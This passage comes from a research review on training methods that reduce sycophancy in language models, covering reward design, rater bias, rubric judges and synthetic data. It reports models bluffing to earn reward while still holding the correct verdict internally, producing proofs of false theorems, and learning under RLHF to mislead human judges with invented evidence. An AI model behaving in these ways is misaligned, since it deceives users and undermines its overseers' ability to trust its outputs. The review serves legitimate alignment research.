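| No pressure, original model | 55.6% | 51.9% | 57.8% | 48.9% | 48.4% | 56.7% |
| Pressure, original model | 12.4% | 18.3% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Pressure, after SFT on SMART's reasoning | 32.2% | 37.5% | 39.4% | 22.7% | 28.5% | 32.8% |
| Pressure, after GRPO | 36.6% | 30.8% | 45.2% | 28.0% | 31.4% | 37.0% |
| Pressure, after SMART | 51.6% | 50.2% | 59.6% | 48.4% | 42.6% | 50.3% |

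SMART recovered most of the accuracy the models had lost under pressure. GRPO recovered less, but the paper's main text doesn't describe the GRPO models' training data, so it is unclear how much of SMART's advantage comes from the search. The comparison with SFT is cleaner because both methods used the same recorded reasoning, and there, rewarding good reasoning worked much better than having the model imitate it.

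A model could also score well under this kind of pressure by rejecting whatever users say. To test for this, Beigi and colleagues took 1,000 questions that the models had first answered wrongly and had the user tentatively suggest the correct answer. Models trained with SMART accepted the correction 65–80% of the time, compared with 36–50% for the GRPO models and 27–47% for models that had imitated synthetic examples of disagreeing with users. Some of the apparent resistance to sycophancy in the other two groups was probably a tendency to stick with their first answer, whether or not it was right.

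What the model learns therefore depends on how often the users in the training problems are right. If they are always wrong, the model can earn rewards by contradicting them. If they are right 60% of the time, a model that has no idea of the answer earns 0.6 per question on average by repeating theirs. A verifiable reward would then teach the model to defer to users, though deferring may be sensible on questions it can't solve.

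On LLaMA2, the only model tested this way, SMART's gains carried over only partly to other kinds of pressure. After training only on challenges to its answers, the model correctly answered 35% of questions with a built-in mistake, compared with 48% after training on such questions directly. Rewording the challenge from "I don't think that's right, are you sure" to "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect" lowered accuracy from 52% to 39%. A model that had learned to check its reasoning shouldn't be so sensitive to wording.

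### A reward in five parts

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) try to teach a model to ignore a user's status while still responding to evidence. They wrote 800 sets of prompts on mathematics, physics, politics and matters of opinion. Each set contains evidence for two opposite answers. The user always asserts the same answer, but may claim to be a student, an expert or a Nobel laureate. The model should change its answer when the evidence changes, and keep it when only the user's credentials change.

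To score a response, the researchers compare it with the answer the model gave to the same evidence without any pressure. A separate language model estimates whether one text supports or contradicts the other. The reward has five parts:

- **Pressure resistance** is higher when the response doesn't contradict the unpressured answer.
- **Context fidelity** is higher when the response matches the unpressured answer's position.
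- **Position consistency** applies only when the evidence goes against the user, and adds or subtracts points depending on whether the response sides with the unpressured answer.
- **The agreement penalty** subtracts points for hedging and for supporting the user's opinion.
- **Factual correctness** gives extra weight to matching the unpressured answer in mathematics and physics.

Despite its name, even the fifth part uses no answer key, so training rewards the model for sticking to its unpressured answer even when that answer was wrong. Working without a key also lets the method cover political questions, which often have none. The agreement penalty applies even when the evidence supports the user, so the other parts have to outweigh it. They apparently did, because Llama 3.1 kept its unpressured position in 98% of the factual cases where the user and the evidence agreed.

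An early version of the training failed because the model began writing very short, hedging replies. These all scored about the same, so the advantages shrank towards zero and learning stopped. The researchers fixed this by starting with supervised fine-tuning on unpressured answers and giving no reward to replies under 60 words.

On the paper's own test, the trained models kept their positions in 97.2% of factual cases and 96.6% of opinion cases on average, up from 96.1% and 94.2%. The gains are small because the models had little room to improve. After training, Llama 3.1's four reported scores on factual questions match its four on opinion questions to four decimal places. This is probably a reporting mistake, so the results need some caution.

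The more useful evidence comes from SycophancyEval, an existing test with forms of pressure that the training did not include. In one part, the user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. Training lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by 16 or 17 percentage points in all five models tested, from 69–80% to 53–64%, so each model still gave sycophantic answers more than half the time.

The two papers report very different results for how often untrained models give in when a user asks "Are you sure?", even though both use SycophancyEval. Mohsin and colleagues report rates of 6% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 2% for a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Beigi and colleagues found that a challenge cut the accuracy of similar models from 52% to 18% and from 58% to 13%. Differences in model versions, prompts or scoring may explain this. The absolute rates clearly depend a lot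 on how researchers run the test, so comparisons within each paper are more reliable than comparisons between them.

### Verdicts that a program cannot confirm

When a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0, saying "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. A guess that is right one time in ten earns 0.1 on average, so training favours guessing. Rewarding admissions of ignorance is the obvious fix, but that reward wouldn't depend on passing a check.

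Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study the effects of such rewards. In one task, a model decides whether a short Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which it claims the function fails, which a program can check. Tests can't prove the answer "correct", because a bug may appear only on untested inputs. In the experiment, "buggy" earns *r* if the function fails on the given input and nothing otherwise. "Correct" always earns a fixed amount *b*, so the model can bluff by giving that answer for a buggy function and still be rewarded.

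If a share *p* of the model's attempts to demonstrate a bug succeed, the average reward for an attempt is *pr*, so bluffing is rewarded more whenever *b* is larger than *pr*. Suppose *r* is 1, *b* is 0.8 and *p* is 0.75. In a group of eight answers about a buggy function, four bluff and four try to demonstrate the bug, three of them successfully. The average reward is 0.775. The study's version of GRPO subtracts this average from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so each bluff has an advantage of 0.025 and the attempts average −0.025. Training makes bluffing slightly more common, even though three of the four attempts succeed.

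The researchers tested this rule on logic puzzles, code and school mathematics, using small models. When honest attempts initially earned more reward than bluffing, no run ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. When attempts earned slightly less, some models recovered because they got better at the task during training, which raised *p*. When attempts earned three times as much as bluffing, two code models became too quick to judge programs faulty and recognized only 45% and 52% of the working ones. A developer therefore has to set the reward within a range, and the range moves as the model improves.

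Models seem able to bluff even when they have the correct answer. On one of the logic tasks, the researchers could still read the correct verdict from the model's internal activity after the model had stopped giving it.

This wasn't a test of sycophancy, and no user expressed an opinion. But a programmer who asks for a code review usually hopes to hear that the code is fine. If a developer rewards an assistant for saying "your code is correct" whenever the tests find no fault, the assistant could learn to reassure people even without training on positive user ratings.

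### Proving what is false

Models that are good at mathematics still accept false mathematical claims, even though the subject should suit verifiable rewards better than almost any other. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) turned 504 problems from 2025 competitions into plausible but false statements. For instance, a problem that asked for the difference between a shape's largest and smallest possible areas became an instruction to show that the difference is 40, which is wrong. A language model drafted the changes, and a medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad checked them.

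The researchers counted a response as sycophantic if the model missed the flaw and produced a supposed proof. Of the ten models, GPT-5 had the lowest rate of sycophantic responses, at 29.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest, at 70.2%. Another language model classified the responses, and it agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 250.

Models that were better at math were generally less sycophantic (a correlation of −0.62 across the ten models), but skill did not eliminate sycophancy. GPT-5 "proved" the false version of 48% of the theorems whose true version it couldn't prove, and of 22% of those it could. For GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model, the two rates were nearly equal, at 43% and 42%.

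GPT-5 was sycophantic on 39% of the problems that asked for a proof. Together with its overall score, this implies a rate of about 12% on problems with a single final answer, which are the easiest kind for a program to check. The researchers say these problems were also generally easier, so better checking during training may not explain the lower rate.

A program that checks formal proofs would reject every proof of a false theorem. But if all the answers in a group fail, GRPO gives the model nothing to learn from, so the developer would also have to reward the model for disproving the statement. Petrov and colleagues found that changes to the prompt and further SFT substantially reduced sycophancy but did not eliminate it. The *BrokenMath* abstract in the programme of the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML still names GPT-5 as the best model, but much stronger mathematical models have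 appeared since, and they may do better.

### Advice without an answer key

People also ask assistants whether a poem is any good, whether to move in with a partner, or whether they were wrong to miss a sister's wedding. No program can look up the answers. A developer could use the majority verdict of a Reddit forum as an answer key, but the forum's members have heard only one side of the story and may share the same prejudices.

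Training on questions with correct answers doesn't seem to help much on questions without them. When Yang and colleagues asked for only a verdict on the Reddit posts in their test, OLMo 3 wrongly cleared the poster 91% of the time before RLVR and 90% afterwards. Tülu 3 did so 99% of the time at both stages. Mohsin and colleagues report that their five-part reward reduced emotional validation and evasive advice on the same benchmark, but not the tendency to accept a user's framing or excuse bad conduct. The models were trained to resist claims of authority, which people seldom make when they want approval for something like missing a wedding.

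Developers can still reward such advice by using a substitute for an answer key, such as a list of criteria or a language model that acts as judge. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that nobody measures how far these substitutes are from the real goal. A rising score may mean the advice is improving, or only that the model has found what the substitute overvalues. Some researchers are trying to do without a key altogether. One example is the "Bayesian Truth Serum" approach in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026).

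Some parts of personal advice have correct answers. If a user plans to leave a job and open a café, a program can check whether the assistant added up the costs correctly and gave the right notice period. It can't check whether the assistant should have called the plan inspiring, and that praise may be what persuades the user to resign.

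## Do hired raters and experts reward less flattery than users do?

Most advice can't be checked against a known correct answer, so someone has to judge it. A developer that doesn't want to rely on users can hire raters instead. Crowdworkers have also tended to choose the more agreeable answer, about as often as real users in the closest comparison available, though a developer might expect strangers to care less about whether the user hears good news.

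### The author-coupling conjecture

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that author-coupled labelling makes models more sycophantic. Their conjecture depends on self-agreement, people's tendency to choose the answer that matches what they already believe. People who state a false belief in a prompt usually hold it. If they also judge the answers, as in author-coupled labelling, nearly all the judges of such prompts share the mistake, whereas independent raters share it only about as often as the public does.

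Suppose raters who hold a false belief choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and raters who don't hold it do so 30% of the time. The last column below uses 60% instead of 30%, on the assumption that outside raters also like to be kind to the user.

| Share of outsiders who hold the belief | Agreement wins when the author judges | Agreement wins when an outsider judges | Agreement wins when a kind outsider judges |
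|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 35% | 62% |
| 40% | 80% | 50% | 68% |
| 70% | 80% | 65% | 74% |

Without the kindness, outsiders favour correction if fewer than 40% of them hold the belief. Independent raters should therefore help most with unusual mistakes and least with popular ones. They should also help when users overrate their own work, since a stranger has no reason to share the user's high opinion of it. With the kindness, raters prefer agreement in every row. Replacing the author with an outsider still weakens that preference but no longer reverses it.

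The conjecture also assumes that people believe what they write in their prompts. Paid raters who have to invent prompts may state beliefs they don't hold, so their judgments may be less biased than those of real users.

A direct test of the conjecture would have users and strangers judge the same answers to the users' prompts, but nobody seems to have published one for flattery. Researchers have used similar designs for other questions. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), people rated the style of conversations they had just taken part in, and three outsiders then answered the same questions about each conversation. *Online vs Offline* (2024) cites earlier work in which participants and outside annotators perceived conversations quite differently. Users and strangers may well differ about flattery too, but these studies don't show which group likes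 it more.

### Three groups of raters

The closest comparison comes from Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They studied human choices in three public datasets:

- Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public who compare answers from different models.
- HH-RLHF, which Anthropic published in 2022, contains choices by crowdworkers, mostly from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk.
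- Community Alignment, from Meta, contains choices by paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

The researchers took up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept the 41,783 in which the user made at least one claim. A language model judged whether each claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

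| | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 28.4% | 35.5% | 15.8% |
| Both answers were equally agreeable | 51.8% | 39.6% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 19.8% | 24.9% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +8.6 points | +10.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.2 points | +14.5 points | +4.1 points |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 points | +3.4 points | −2.3 points |

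Crowdworkers had a slightly larger overall gap than Arena voters, but only because the answers they compared were less often tied. When one answer was more agreeable, both groups preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. Community Alignment's annotators preferred it 52% of the time, close to indifference.

Much of this preference is harmless, because the more agreeable answer is often better when the user is right. The grader also flagged inappropriate agreement, which was only slightly more common in preferred answers than in the alternatives, by 2.0 points in Chatbot Arena, 2.3 in HH-RLHF and 0.1 in Community Alignment. People also avoided answers that wrongly contradicted the user, which were 4.1 points less common among preferred answers than among the alternatives in Chatbot Arena. A developer that penalized all agreement would also lose this useful part of the signal.

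The results for invalid moral claims are more worrying. Arena voters favoured agreement much more strongly than either group of paid raters did, as one would expect if people dislike hearing that they have treated someone badly. Their preference for agreement also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points when a mistake would do little harm to 16.3 when it could do a lot. Among crowdworkers, it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. This might be because a real user has more invested in a serious question than a crowdworker who made it up.

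But users didn't always favour agreement more than paid raters did. When people made an invalid claim and invited criticism, Arena voters preferred the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points, while crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable one by 6.7 points and Community Alignment's annotators by 4.1. Some users evidently reward criticism when they ask for it.

### Why the comparison does not settle the question

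These results offer less support for independent raters than they seem to, because raters in all three datasets often judged answers to their own messages. Arena voters ask the questions themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe HH-RLHF's crowdworkers as choosing as if they had written the requests, but Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the crowdworkers did write them. Community Alignment's annotators began with prompts that the researchers supplied and then moved on to their own. Even in conversations that opened with a supplied prompt, they wrote every later message.

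The instructions differed too. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest answer, and told them that "lying isn't helpful". In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) told the Community Alignment annotators to rely solely on their own opinions and rank answers by how well the answers fitted their values. This was practically telling annotators to reward agreement with themselves, yet Community Alignment had the smallest gap. That is some evidence against the conjecture, although other differences between the datasets could have hidden the effect.

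One such difference is in the answers people choose between. An Arena voter usually compares answers from two models. An annotator for Community Alignment chose among four answers, and in the first turn the researchers had a model write three of them to express different values. A grieving person might choose a religious answer over a secular one, or the reverse, without considering which agrees with her more. If the answers differ mainly in their values, the choices are weak evidence about flattery.

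People also asked about different things in each dataset. Factual claims appeared in 92% of HH-RLHF examples but 59% of Community Alignment examples, which had more claims about users themselves and their relationships. Chatbot Arena had the largest share of users who seemed closed to criticism. Comparing only invalid moral claims removes some of these differences, but the specific claims and answers still varied.

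Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to rule out language and nationality as explanations. The overall gap in Community Alignment was 0.7 points for English-language examples, but among American annotators the gap on invalid factual claims was 10.1 points in favour of agreement. That estimate comes from 375 comparisons, and one annotator's choice among four answers can produce several of them, so the margin of error is more than 7 points either way. It still shows that a dataset with almost no overall gap can favour agreement on claims that need correction.

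The choice of grading model adds more uncertainty. When two other language models regraded part of the data, the overall gap was again positive in every dataset and smallest in Community Alignment. But their grades often differed from the original model's on which answer in a pair was more agreeable, and one model's grades showed a larger gap in Chatbot Arena than in HH-RLHF. The comparison can't establish whether users or crowdworkers favour agreement more.

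Meta also employed the researchers who produced the comparison, and three of them had helped create Community Alignment, the dataset that came out best. They published their methods and code, so others can check the result, but the overlap makes an independent replication desirable.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these choices, so the gaps don't show how sycophantic such models would be. Training on labels from the people who wrote the prompts doesn't always make a model less truthful. Bai and colleagues found that their training improved large models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

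Community Alignment could provide a better test, because the same annotators judged answers to supplied prompts and to their own under the same instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report separate results by language and country, but not by who wrote the prompt. An even better test would have a second annotator judge the same answers to the first annotator's prompts. If prompt writers chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time and other annotators chose it 52% of the time, about 800 independent choices from each group, excluding ties, would usually be enough to detect the difference.

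### Giving raters something to choose between

A rater can't reward a correction if every answer agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues point out that only a comparison between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can teach a reward model to favour either kind. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 85% of the time. If it writes two answers independently, both agree with the user in 72% of pairs, and only 26% of pairs contain one answer of each kind. With four answers, 48% of sets contain both kinds, and hiring more independent raters would make no difference to the other 52%.

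Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with cultural values. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers written to express different values, and people's preferences varied widely. But 21 language models nearly always gave secular answers that emphasized individual choice. When a model wrote four answers in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases on average. When the prompt asked for four answers with diverse values, the average rose to 60%.

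Varying the candidate answers made a large difference to training. In one test, researchers tried to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to favour traditional values, using a language model as the judge to choose the winning answers. With ordinary answers to choose from, the trained model's responses were no more traditional than the original's, winning 49% of comparisons. With deliberately varied answers, they won 81%. Both runs used the same judge and training method.

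A developer could do the same for sycophancy by asking a model to write one answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. The two answers should be equally warm and well written. Otherwise, raters may choose the agreeing answer for its cheerful tone, and the reward model may learn to favour agreement as well as a cheerful tone.

### Experts who write the marking scheme

Experts should share fewer of the user's mistakes, at least in their own field. They may also notice problems that users don't, as OpenAI's expert testers did with the GPT-4o update. But an expert who compares two finished answers can still prefer the one that is kinder to the user.

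A written marking scheme, or rubric, reduces this risk because the expert decides what a good answer should contain before seeing one. For *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical advice, OpenAI had 262 physicians write rubrics for 5,000 conversations, with more than 48,000 criteria in total. Each criterion adds or subtracts points, and a language model checks whether the answer meets it.

In an invented example, a user with a cold wants antibiotics. A physician might give an answer 7 points for explaining that antibiotics don't work against viruses, 5 for listing symptoms that need urgent attention, and −8 for recommending antibiotics. Whether or not the user is disappointed, an answer that recommends antibiotics and lists the symptoms scores −3, while one that explains why antibiotics won't help and lists the symptoms scores 12.

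However, an answer that meets all the criteria and also praises the user's medical instincts still scores 12. The physician could have penalized the praise only by anticipating it when writing the rubric. Rubrics therefore work better against flattery that changes the medical advice than against flattery that is merely added to it.

HealthBench doesn't report a score for sycophancy, so it can't show how far physicians' criteria reduce sycophancy. It is a benchmark, but developers can use rubrics like these as training rewards. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. The models improved on HealthBench, but language models wrote the training rubrics with the help of reference answers, and the researchers didn't measure sycophancy. The case for using expert rubrics to reduce flattery is therefore mostly theoretical.

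One objection to hiring experts is the cost. Community Alignment's annotators earned $28–90 an hour, depending on country and education, and practising doctors would probably charge more. If a doctor charges $150 an hour and takes 20 minutes to write the criteria for one prompt, each rubric costs $50. Rubrics for about 31,000 prompts, the number Bhattacharjee and colleagues used in a separate training experiment, would cost roughly $1.5 million. But a developer can use a rubric to score any number of new answers to the same prompt, whereas a comparison covers only the answers the rater saw.

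Experts also disagree with each other. OpenAI found that its automated grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed among themselves. That is reassuring about the grader, but it also means some of the score depends on which physician a developer asks. Disagreement would presumably be worse on questions such as whether to leave a job, where it isn't clear who the experts are.

The choice of rater matters a lot. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from choosing between two answers at random. The researchers weren't necessarily right when they disagreed with the crowdworkers, but training on their judgments would have rewarded quite different answers.

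A developer could instead have experts write answers and let cheaper raters choose between those and the model's. Bai and colleagues tried a version of this, hiring professional writers to compose helpful and honest answers. Crowdworkers preferred the trained model's answers about 57% of the time. The researchers caution that this result may not reflect performance on real tasks, but it does suggest that ordinary raters can prefer a model's answers to good ones written by professionals.

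### Raters who believe the wrong answer

Raters can also reward a false answer because it convinces them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that crowdworkers in the HH-RLHF dataset were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Those crowdworkers wrote their own prompts, so this doesn't show what independent raters would do. In a separate test, crowdworkers judged answers to prompts that contained common misconceptions. They usually preferred a truthful correction, but they sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer, especially when the misconception was hard to recognize. Reward models made similar mistakes.

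Later measurements suggest that the general preference for sycophantic answers is small. Cheng and colleagues (2026), cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, found more social sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets, but the differences were small. A small average preference can still matter if training makes sycophantic answers more convincing.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge models' answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. After RLHF, people approved more of the models' answers, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. The models had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence,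 and to write faulty programs that were harder to check.

The people in this experiment missed mistakes because they didn't have time to find them, not because they were defending their own opinions, so replacing users with independent raters wouldn't have solved the problem. In programming, users may even be better judges than raters if they run the code and discover that it fails. The experiment wasn't about sycophancy, but a model that can make any wrong answer look right can also do this for a wrong answer that agrees with the user.

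The crowdworkers who compared answers for HH-RLHF showed a simple form of the same weakness, often preferring answers with web links that didn't work. Bai and colleagues didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and had chosen them mainly for the quality of their writing because they thought good writers would also be good judges. At one stage, about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of the data, so a few people's blind spots could affect much of the training.

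A second set of judgments can sometimes show when an assistant is exploiting flaws in the first. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and then trained an assistant using rewards from only one of them. After about 150,000 training examples, that reward model began to score the assistant higher than the other one did, evidently because the assistant was learning to exploit its quirks. But both halves of the data came from the same pool of crowdworkers, so this test can't detect a weakness that all the workers share, such as trusting a confident tone.

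Community Alignment had stricter quality controls, including a training phase, attention tests and checks on the reasons annotators gave for their choices. These controls can catch careless annotators, but not careful ones who believe a false answer. Its annotators also earned a fixed hourly rate, so they had no direct financial reason to look for hidden mistakes.

A bonus for accuracy, like the one in Gujarat, would give raters a reason to look up a citation or run a program before approving it. They would also need enough time to check, because a bonus can't help a rater who has only three minutes to review a hundred lines of code.

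## Can AI judges and synthetic data replace the user's verdict?

Human raters are slow and expensive, and a well-written wrong answer can fool them. A developer can instead have a language model judge the answers, or train on invented conversations in which the right answer is fixed in advance. It can also reward a model based on how its answers compare with one another, or penalize the model for agreeing with a false claim. None of these methods requires a verdict from the user, but the developer still chooses the criteria or examples, and the models involved have usually already learned from human approval.

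### Judging by written principles

Anthropic made AI feedback well known in 2022 with *Constitutional AI*, a method for making an assistant less harmful with a short list of written principles. In the first stage, the assistant answered a prompt, criticized its answer according to a principle and rewrote it. Anthropic then used the rewritten answers for SFT. In the second stage, a language model chose which of two answers better followed a principle, and Anthropic trained a reward model on those choices. People still judged which answers were helpful, so human approval remained part of the reward.

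Some newer methods skip the reward model. An AI judge reads the user's message, the assistant's answer and a rubric, then gives a score that training uses directly.

Shapira and colleagues think their results support this kind of feedback, since rules and models might avoid the biases of human raters. But that depends on the rules, because a developer who wants a warm and supportive assistant can easily write criteria that favour agreement.

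### Criteria that reward agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who also compared the human preference datasets, tested this. They started with 3,602 values, such as courtesy and empathy, based on a study of real conversations with AI, and chose 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, wrote a rubric for each value, under instructions that didn't mention sycophancy.

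Some of the rubrics rewarded it anyway. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that encourage users, "validate their views, and avoid expressing doubt or uncertainty". The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a second rubric that rewarded roughly the opposite, such as honest criticism instead of support.

The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, on each of the 40 rubrics and one more copy on a neutral rubric. Each run lasted 1,000 GRPO steps, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B judged every answer on a scale from 1 to 5.

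| Rubric | Average rate of inappropriate agreement after training |
|---|---|
| Emphasizes the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Suppresses the value | 36.93% |

The difference between emphasizing and suppressing a value averaged about 3 percentage points and was in the same direction for all 20 values. Supportiveness had the largest difference, at 6 points. The average difference was 0.3 points at step 10, 1.1 at step 250 and 1.7 at step 500, and it was still growing when training ended.

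These effects are modest for rubrics that favoured agreement so openly. The opposite rubrics had more discouraging results. Although many of them explicitly rewarded correcting the user, on average they reduced inappropriate agreement by only about one point compared with the neutral rubric. Longer training might reduce it further.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values and got mixed results. Emphasizing "realistic expectations" or "clinical precision" produced less inappropriate agreement than suppressing that value, while emphasizing "context-awareness" produced more. The context-awareness rubric rewards answers that fit the user's "evident worldview", and a developer might well ask for such answers without thinking of flattery.

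Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in deployed systems. They used one small model and picked the values to find an effect. A real rubric would probably also include accuracy, which should limit the damage.

### Opinions that carry no information

A developer can avoid judging answers altogether by writing the right ones in advance. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google did this in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023). The procedure has five steps:

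1. Take a claim that is known to be true or false.
2. Attach an opinion from an invented user, choosing at random whether the user is right.
3. Write the correct response from a template, ignoring the user's opinion.
4. Remove any claim that the model gets wrong even without the opinion.
5. Mix the remaining examples with ordinary instruction data and use them for SFT.

In an invented example, a user writes, "I'm a linguist with 20 years' experience, and I think 'The soup was cold and the waiter was rude' is a positive review. Do you agree?" The model is trained to answer, "No, the review is negative." In another example, a user with the same credentials says the review is negative, and the model is trained to agree. Since the users are right half the time, the model can't learn the correct responses by always agreeing or always disagreeing, so it has to read the review.

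*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) follows Wei and colleagues' code and describes the templates and the filter. The filter matters because a model that doesn't know whether a claim is true can't learn to rely on its own knowledge about it. If SFT data written by commercial assistants passes on their flattery, bare templates also help by giving the model much less flattery to copy.

Later tests of the method have had very different results. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Serhii Mytsyk and colleagues at Cornell University tried it on SmolLM3, using 800 true/false questions with and without a user's opinion. On 100 separate test questions, adding a user's opinion changed about 24% of the model's answers before training and 1% after. The model's accuracy on questions without an opinion also rose slightly.

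The method did much less for mathematics. Petrov and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on examples selected from a pool of about 13,000. They aimed 90% of the selection at sycophancy and used valid problems for the rest, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse legitimate ones. The rate at which the model "proved" false theorems fell only from 55.6% to 51.0%. It got better at noticing that something was wrong, but often couldn't work out what the problem should have been.

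The difference likely arises because SmolLM3 could already answer most of the questions correctly. A model that can name the capital of Myanmar only has to stop deferring to the user. That wouldn't help a model that can't determine whether a theorem is true, because it has nothing better to rely on.

*MONICA* (2025) describes a preference-training version, which uses DPO on 2,000 pairs of responses to make three reasoning models favour the more independent and factual response. Another variant, supervised pinpoint tuning, uses SFT but changes only the parts of the network that seem most responsible for sycophancy, to try to protect the model's other abilities. When the Cornell researchers tried this, users' opinions changed only 3% of the answers. But when they used a prompt that also asked for a percentage, the model was less accurate than before training, by 12 points when the user's opinion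 was present and 15 points when it wasn't. The model had apparently learned something specific to one style of prompt.

Training on synthetic disagreement may also make models stubborn. In the experiments by Beigi and colleagues, models that had imitated it often rejected a user's correct suggestion. The random opinions in the training data may contribute to this, because they give no evidence about the right answer. A real user who thinks the assistant has misread her tax form is often right.

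### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Synthetic data still requires someone to know which claims are true. The Cornell researchers' main proposal avoids this requirement by using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that the economist Dražen Prelec published in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check.

Each person in such a survey gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. The rule rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. People usually expect an opinion to be more common if they hold it themselves, so the group's average prediction tends to be lower than that of the opinion's holders. Under Prelec's assumptions, each person therefore does best by answering honestly.

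In the Cornell version, the "people" are 64 responses that one model writes to the same prompt. The prompt contains a true/false question and a user's opinion. Each response gives an answer and a predicted percentage of "true" answers, and its reward is the sum of two scores:

- information score = log(actual share giving this answer / predicted share)
- prediction score = −KL(actual shares, this response's predicted shares)

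The predicted share in the first score is the geometric mean of the whole group's predictions. The second score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. GRPO then makes responses with higher rewards more likely.

Suppose the question is whether Naypyidaw is the capital of Myanmar. It is, but the user insists that the capital is Yangon. A group of four responses might score as follows.

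| Answer | Predicted share of "true" | Information score | Prediction score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 40% | +0.92 | −0.02 | +0.90 |
| True | 20% | +0.92 | −0.22 | +0.69 |
| False | 20% | −0.43 | −0.22 | −0.65 |
| False | 10% | −0.43 | −0.51 | −0.94 |

Half the responses were "true", while the geometric mean of the predictions was 20%. Because "true" was more common than predicted, training makes that answer more likely, without anyone looking up the capital.

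The result depends heavily on the predictions. If all four responses had predicted 80%, the two correct answers would have scored −0.69 and the two that followed the user +0.69. This could easily happen, because the model is prompted to predict the percentage of people on Earth who would answer "true", not the percentage of its own responses that would. It may reasonably predict that most people know a capital city, even when half its responses defer to the user.

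The researchers expect the predictions to become more accurate during training, after which honest answers should have the advantage. They predicted that sycophancy would rise briefly before falling. Four of their five runs with this type of reward showed such a rise, though it could be noise. They prove that, under their assumptions and in large enough groups, honest answers earn more reward on average than sycophantic ones, but not that training will make the model more honest.

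### What the truth serum achieved

Training SmolLM3 with the truth serum reward reduced how often it changed its answer when a user gave an opinion, from 23% to 4%. Its accuracy on questions with a user opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Rewarding correct answers instead reduced changed answers to 5% and raised accuracy by 17 points, so the truth serum did about as well without an answer key. The experiment used 100 test questions and one training run for each reward, too few to detect a small difference between them.

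Training with the truth serum took roughly 80 times as much computation as training on synthetic data, because the model has to write 64 responses, with reasoning, for every question. Synthetic data also gave slightly better results. The truth serum therefore makes sense mainly for questions without known answers. But the researchers tested it only on questions with known answers, and only with true/false answers or a choice between two options. They haven't shown that it works for advice about a marriage or a business plan.

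Results for other models were weaker. On the true/false questions, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 did not clearly change their answers less often, though Qwen3 started at only 10% and had less room to improve. Phi-3 clearly improved under one of two prompts, but only after the researchers chose a version of it by hand, because their automatic rule had selected one that gave the same answer with and without the user's opinion. All five models held their positions longer when the user kept objecting, and the overall improvement was statistically significant for three of them.

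It is also unclear why the method works. Rewarding only accurate predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full reward, although the prediction score doesn't depend on the response's own answer. The researchers say their theory can't explain this result. Rewarding only surprisingly common answers failed because the model began to give one answer to almost everything.

Some of the model's published reasoning suggests part of the problem was confusion about which sentence to judge. In one example, a user claims prenatal vitamins cause birth defects, and the question is whether pregnant people should take them. Before training, the model reasons that the user is wrong and that the vitamins are necessary, then answers "false". It may have been judging the user's claim instead of answering the question. If so, some of the improvement came from clearing up this confusion rather than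 from learning to resist the user.

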